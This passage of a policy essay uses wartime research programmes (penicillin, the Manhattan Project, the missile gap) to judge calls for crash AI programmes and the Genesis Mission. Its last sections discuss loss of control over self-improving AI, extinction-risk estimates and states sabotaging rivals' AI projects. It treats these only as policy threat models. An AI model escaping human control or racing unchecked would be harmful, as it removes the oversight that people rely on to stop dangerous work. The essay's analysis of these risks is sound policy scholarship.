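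Money was less of a constraint than people. Roosevelt could multiply the research budget in a year, but training a physicist takes much longer, so most physicists who worked on radar had to leave other work. James Conant, who ran the weapons side of the OSRD, wrote that pure science had mostly stopped advancing during the war. Field (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, writes that work on new civilian goods also stopped for a time. The Patent Office ordered some inventors to keep their inventions secret, so other researchers could not build on them.

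The concentration of research in a few fields continued after the war. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat find that American invention as a whole shifted permanently towards electronics and communications. Officials who chose radar to help win the war therefore also influenced what civilian engineers worked on decades later, an effect nobody had asked them to consider.

Bush thought the war had used up scientific knowledge faster than anyone was replacing it. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, he argued that the OSRD had depended on basic research from before the war and that the government should now pay for more. He was particularly worried about training, estimating that about 150,000 more students would have earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology if not for the war, and that by 1955 the country would be short about 17,000 people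 with advanced degrees.

Bush was asking for money, so he had a reason to emphasise the damage. The wartime laboratories also trained thousands of students and recent graduates, some of whom later ran large research programmes. But penicillin supports his first point, since Fleming and the Oxford team had done the essential science before the OSRD existed. The effect of a gap in basic research is also easy to miss. If a discovery takes twenty years to become useful, as undirected science sometimes did in Project Hindsight, losing five years of research in the early 1940s would have meant fewer new technologies in the early 1960s. By then hardly anyone would have blamed the war, and Gross and Sampat accept that it is hard to tell what people would have invented without it.

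### Whether a wartime year is worth a hundred others

Vitalik Buterin's plan for a temporary shutdown of AI computing relies on his remark that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Penicillin seems at first to support him. After a decade of almost no progress, American companies went from making enough to treat perhaps 40 patients a month to making enough for more than 100,000 in about two years.

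The remark is very hard to believe if taken literally, though. It would mean that the three years from late 1941 to late 1944 were worth 300 ordinary years, and that without the war the drug would have become widely available around 2240, even though the Oxford team had already purified it and shown that it cured infected mice. The earlier decade looks so unproductive mainly because few people were working on the problem, so almost any serious effort would look a hundred times better by comparison.

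Anders Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade or more, which gives a more realistic ratio. If about four years of intense work did what would otherwise have taken fourteen, each of those years achieved as much as three or four ordinary ones. The ratio could be higher, since Sandberg's decade is a minimum, but it would have to be many times higher to reach a hundred.

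At four times today's pace, a defence that would otherwise take 30 years to develop would take seven and a half, far longer than the shutdown Buterin proposes.

The ratio also depends on what is holding the work back. It was very high for growing penicillin, where the main shortages were of equipment, factories and cooperation. It was much lower for synthesizing the drug, because the necessary knowledge did not exist. In the malaria programme, the most important new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war, and soldiers took atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Researchers mainly had to show that atabrine was safe and effective.

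A country can't put everything into wartime mode at once. Manufacturing as a whole produced far more during the war by using more people and machines, but by Field's figures it used them less efficiently.

### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and put people on the moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Gross and Sampat list this among the campaigns whose supporters took the Manhattan Project as their model.

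Researchers in 1971 knew much less about cancer than the OSRD's scientists had known about penicillin. They had drugs that killed fast-growing cells, and over the next decade they used them to cure many children with leukaemia and most men with testicular cancer. But they did not isolate a human gene that drives cancer until the early 1980s. Cancer is also many different diseases, each with its own causes. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

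Some of the money paid for basic biology that helped later researchers design drugs against particular mutations. One of the first, imatinib, turned a usually fatal form of leukaemia into a disease that most patients live with for many years. It reached American patients in 2001, thirty years after the Act.

A crash programme can sometimes succeed even when basic knowledge is lacking. When the OSRD's predecessor began paying for research on atomic fission in 1940, physicists had known about fission for less than two years, and much of the early money went on basic measurements. But they already had a theory they could use to decide what to measure, and by the end of 1942 they had produced a controlled chain reaction. Cancer researchers had no comparable theory in 1971, and they often had to follow patients for years to find out whether a treatment worked, whereas doctors using penicillin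 could often tell within days.

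## Risk, error and stopping under wartime urgency

Many of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb hurried because they thought Germany might build one first. Fear of an enemy can justify not only spending money quickly but also taking risks that people would refuse in peacetime, because people may die if a safety test gives the enemy another six months, just as they may if the test is skipped.

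This argument from urgency depends on four conditions:

1. The threat is real, so the enemy has a serious chance of getting a decisive weapon.
2. The technology would protect people from that threat.
3. Having it sooner would change the outcome.
4. The work stops, or its aims change, when the threat ends.

People easily forget the fourth condition. If the extra danger was acceptable only because of the threat, anyone who wants to continue after the threat ends needs a new reason.

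### How much danger a threat can justify

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a country can develop a weapon either carefully or in a hurry. If its rival gets the weapon first, the loss is 100. Hurrying cuts the chance of that by three-quarters, but it adds a 1% chance of an accident ten times as bad, which is an expected loss of 10. Let p be the chance that the rival would beat a careful programme. The expected losses are

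careful programme: 100 × p

hurried programme: 25 × p + 10

| Chance that the rival would be first (p) | Expected loss if careful | Expected loss if hurried | Largest added accident risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.3 | 0.08% |
| 5% | 5 | 11.3 | 0.4% |
| 13.3% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1% |
| 30% | 30 | 17.5 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50 | 22.5 | 3.8% |

Hurrying makes sense here only if p is above about 13%. The accident risk worth accepting is proportional to p, so a government that overestimates its rival's chances tenfold will accept ten times too much risk. If it instead puts p at 5% when p is really 50%, it will choose the careful programme, and its expected loss will be 50 instead of 22.5. A government usually knows less about p than about the other numbers, because rivals hide their work.

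The table also assumes that the rival doesn't react. Suppose p is 20%, so that hurrying seems to cut the expected loss from 20 to 15. If the rival finds out and speeds up as well, its chance of being first might fall to 15% instead of 5%. The expected loss is then 25, compared with 20 for going carefully. The rival's haste may also cause an accident.

### The fear of a German bomb

In 1942 the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had excellent physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and had started earlier,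 an assumption that also supported his request for a bigger effort.

That same month Germany decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), the armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Its physicists continued fairly small-scale reactor research.

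The Allies found this out gradually.

| Date | What the Allies believed or learned |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton warns that German bombs could fall in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who runs the American project, agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but refuses to rule it out |
| June 1944 | The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, describes the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense |
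| November 1944 | Allied investigators find documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany has no bomb |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests its first bomb |

The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of the investigation in Europe, later called the Strasbourg documents "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time he was less sure and wanted to confirm the conclusion with further searches.

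The second condition was doubtful from the start, because an American bomb could not stop a German one from destroying London. Rotblat (2001) explains in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the scientists relied on deterrence, believing that only the threat of immediate retaliation would keep Hitler from using his bomb. Deterrence might have failed against Hitler, who in March 1945 ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges and factories. Sabotage dealt with the threat more directly. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at the plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor research. But nobody could be sure that sabotage alone would be enough.

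Germany never came close to building a bomb and surrendered before the American one was ready, so the project's speed made no difference to the German threat. It mattered a great deal afterwards, because by Sandberg's estimate the project brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade or more. The project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Spies later passed the design to Moscow.

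The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Houghton, in a doctoral thesis on atomic intelligence, finds that American experts had agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date. Within seven years, the United States had badly overestimated Germany and underestimated the Soviet Union. A government that learned from the German case to dismiss such alarms would have been wrong about the Soviet one.

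### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the matter seriously enough to travel by train to discuss it with Compton.

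The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the gas faster than the gas loses energy as radiation. Hans Bethe found this extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later did more detailed calculations at Los Alamos. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin concluded that the energy losses always exceeded the gains.

Many people know the story as a gamble with the world, largely because of an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, which says that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's figure as one in three million, about nine times smaller.

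Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that no such probability ever existed. The method supports him, since it compares two rates of energy flow and doesn't produce a probability. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Buck's article is therefore poor evidence of how the scientists decided.

Even so, three in a million is useful for judging how much risk a war can justify. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people in six years, or 32,000 a day. If only people then alive count, the risk would be worth taking to shorten such a war by a little over five hours. Counting everyone who might ever live, as Bostrom does in calculating the value of the future, makes the risk far too high for almost any military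 gain.

Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By the day of the test, Germany had been out of the war for ten weeks, so a limit chosen with the Nazis in mind should have become much stricter. In the end this didn't matter, because the physics ruled out the disaster.

It is less clear how sure the scientists were entitled to be. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that he had been completely certain before the test. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so experiments could not rule the disaster out. In the early 1950s researchers at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure this and found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. The report's assumption had therefore been cautious, which supports Bethe's confidence. Still, the report ended by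 calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking.

A calculation can also contain a mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 such calculations contains a serious error, and that such an error leaves a 1% chance of disaster. The overall risk is then at least one in 100,000, about three times the limit Buck reported, however small the calculated risk. This is why a second team should check the work independently, although that check is easy to cut in wartime.

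### Going on after the German threat had ended

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left the project on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist known to have done so on grounds of conscience. He explains in the *Rotblat Account* that his reason for working on the bomb disappeared when it became clear that Germany had given up on building one. Groves had already shaken him in March 1944 by remarking over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

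Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others privately agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression from conversations, some of them much later. He also doubted that he would act differently if a similar war came.

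Secrecy made it harder for others to follow Rotblat in leaving the project. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying, and although he could show that much of it was invented, they forbade him to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he thought the project had lost its purpose. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The usual defence of those who pressed on is that they could not have known. This is convincing for 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article calls the race a mistake, but accepts that the scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb with the information they had. In the illustration above, even a 30% chance of a German bomb would justify considerable danger.

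The defence is weaker for 1944. That January, Groves wrote that the Allies could not disregard the possibility of a German bomb until they had explained away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. He had a point, because spies who found no evidence of a secret factory might have missed it. But nobody can fully meet that standard while a secretive enemy is still fighting. If a project can stop only with such proof, it will continue until the enemy surrenders, as this one did, and by then it may have another purpose.

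The new purpose was to defeat Japan, which had no serious atomic programme. Vannevar Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that using the bomb against Japan would mean a different emphasis from using it against Germany. There was a strong case for ending the war sooner, because people were dying in large numbers across Asia and American commanders planned to invade Japan on 1 November 1945. But this was an argument for using a weapon to win a war, and many of the scientists had joined to stop an enemy from using one first.

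It also depends on how much the bomb shortened the war. In 1946 the official US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Historians have since questioned that certainty, and still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about the August surrender. If the survey was right, the bombs shortened the war by at most about four and a half months. That could still have saved many lives, but the bombs also killed 100,000 to 200,000 people.

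Some scientists argued for changing the aims instead of stopping. In June 1945 seven of them at Compton's laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They expected other countries to have bombs within a few years, and thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the weapons. They suggested demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. A panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence answered that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. One worry was that a failed demonstration would encourage Japan to fight on. There would also be very few bombs to spare.

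Leo Szilard had helped start the project in 1939 by drafting Albert Einstein's letter of warning to Roosevelt. On 17 July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Groves's office held the petition until 1 August. As far as historians know, Truman never saw it before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, or afterwards.

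Szilard had to send his objection through the organisation he was objecting to. A government that means to stop a project when the threat ends could make stopping more likely by setting review dates in advance and assigning the reviews to people who don't run the project. In 1944 such reviewers could have compared the British findings with Groves's doubts. They might have let the work continue because of Japan, but somebody would have had to make that decision openly within the government.

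### The missile gap

The United States soon believed it was in another race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. In early 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. American politicians began to talk of a "missile gap", and in 1959 the secretary of defence told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States.

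*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history written for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compares an official estimate completed in early 1960 with what the Soviet Union really had.

| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers, actual number | Intelligence agencies' estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
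| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts saw that the Soviet Union was still testing its first ICBM and concluded that it would deploy many, at a rate based on what one or two factories could make. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design.

There had been signs of this. A panel of experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959. The Soviet Union had carried out only 15 when the panel met in August, and the panel correctly concluded that this was not a crash programme. But it still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. In early 1960 the CIA had not found a single launch site, and the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts were trying to locate the missiles.

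Satellite photographs and other new evidence largely settled the question in 1961. That September's intelligence estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Later analysis produced the figure of exactly four that some accounts, including the one in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attribute to this estimate. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, dissented and put the number at about 50. The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time.

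The American build-up continued after the error came to light. The new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, yet by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. The original estimate can't justify what the United States built after abandoning it. Defenders of the build-up can point out that the Soviet Union later built a comparable force, so the threat did become real, but critics can reply that it was partly responding to the American missiles, as the rival does in the illustration. It is hard to tell how much each side was reacting to the other.

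The episode is also a good argument for spending on intelligence before weapons. A satellite programme costs far less than a thousand missiles, and better information would have been useful whether the threat was large or small.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project in peacetime

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most mental work. It made the argument from urgency, with China as the rival instead of Germany.

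China is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in atomic weapons. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article could dismiss some warnings of an "AI gap" as overheated, because the United States and its allies were well ahead in chips and research. By September 2026 Amodei put the American lead at no more than 6–12 months. The Bulletin article warned that countries can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and software is harder to count by satellite than missile launchers. A government may therefore struggle to tell whether it is ahead.

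In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that AI is a matter of national security but think a race for dominance would endanger everyone. If one country hurries and loses control of its AI, every country suffers. If it succeeds and keeps control, its rivals may be at its mercy, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

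Their argument challenges the third condition, since speed doesn't help a country whose rivals can stop it. But their claim that sabotage is fairly easy is a judgement, and it may become less true if governments protect or disperse their data centres. An attack on a nuclear power's data centre might also start the war that the threat of sabotage is meant to prevent. Still, they are right that the situation differs from the 1940s. The Manhattan Project was largely hidden from Germany and out of its reach, whereas satellites can see a giant data centre and hackers may be able to get inside it.

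The danger of haste is also harder to calculate. Physicists could check whether the air would burn by comparing two rates, but nobody has a comparable calculation for losing control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Even the lower figure is more than 30,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. Hinton's estimate is a personal judgement about AI as a whole, and haste would add only part of that risk. But even if haste added only a hundredth of the lower figure, that would be more than 300 times Compton's supposed limit.

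Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has since become head of AI at Meta, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that in November 2026 he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". Like some Los Alamos scientists, he is warning about a technology he is still helping to build.

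In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, which links AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories to speed up scientific research. The Chinese site Huxiu reports that officials have compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Its goal is much broader, though. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

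Genesis doesn't fit the argument from urgency very well. It covers fields from nuclear energy to cosmology, and no single enemy weapon would make all of this work necessary or end the need for it by disappearing. Its director, Darío Gil, has called it "a decade-long endeavor" (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). It is closer to uniform acceleration than to threat response. It may still be a good idea, given the high average return on research, but its supporters should make that case instead of relying on the memory of a war.

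Its budget isn't on a wartime scale either. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing power and access to AI models. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output in 1944 alone. Even if the agencies spent $5 billion in one year, that would be roughly 0.016% of today's annual output of about $31 trillion, a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's share.

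Congress hasn't treated the Genesis Mission as an emergency. By late November 2026 both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, and a temporary budget kept the department's funding at the previous year's level until 11 December. The mission has still grown. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. The department had received more than 5,000 applications for the first 278 of them.

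Some scientists worry that the mission will displace other research. It reviews projects after a short time and drops the weaker ones, much as a venture capital fund does, and Huxiu reports concern that this will harm long-term basic research. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Displacing other research matters more here than in 1942, when losing some basic research for a few years was plainly better than losing the war.

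Other critics think the comparison itself is misleading. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, blames nuclear analogies for misdirecting AI policy. The historian Adam Tooze points out in a Financial Times column that scientists, soldiers and officials ran the bomb project, whereas the main figures in AI are business people with large conflicts of interest. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* similarly notes that the government started and oversaw the atomic project and controlled the technology afterwards.

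This difference affects the fourth condition most. Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order. Without new legal powers, no American official can order several competing AI companies to stop. The 2024 recommendation set a goal of reaching artificial general intelligence first, but did not specify what evidence about China would be a reason to slow down.
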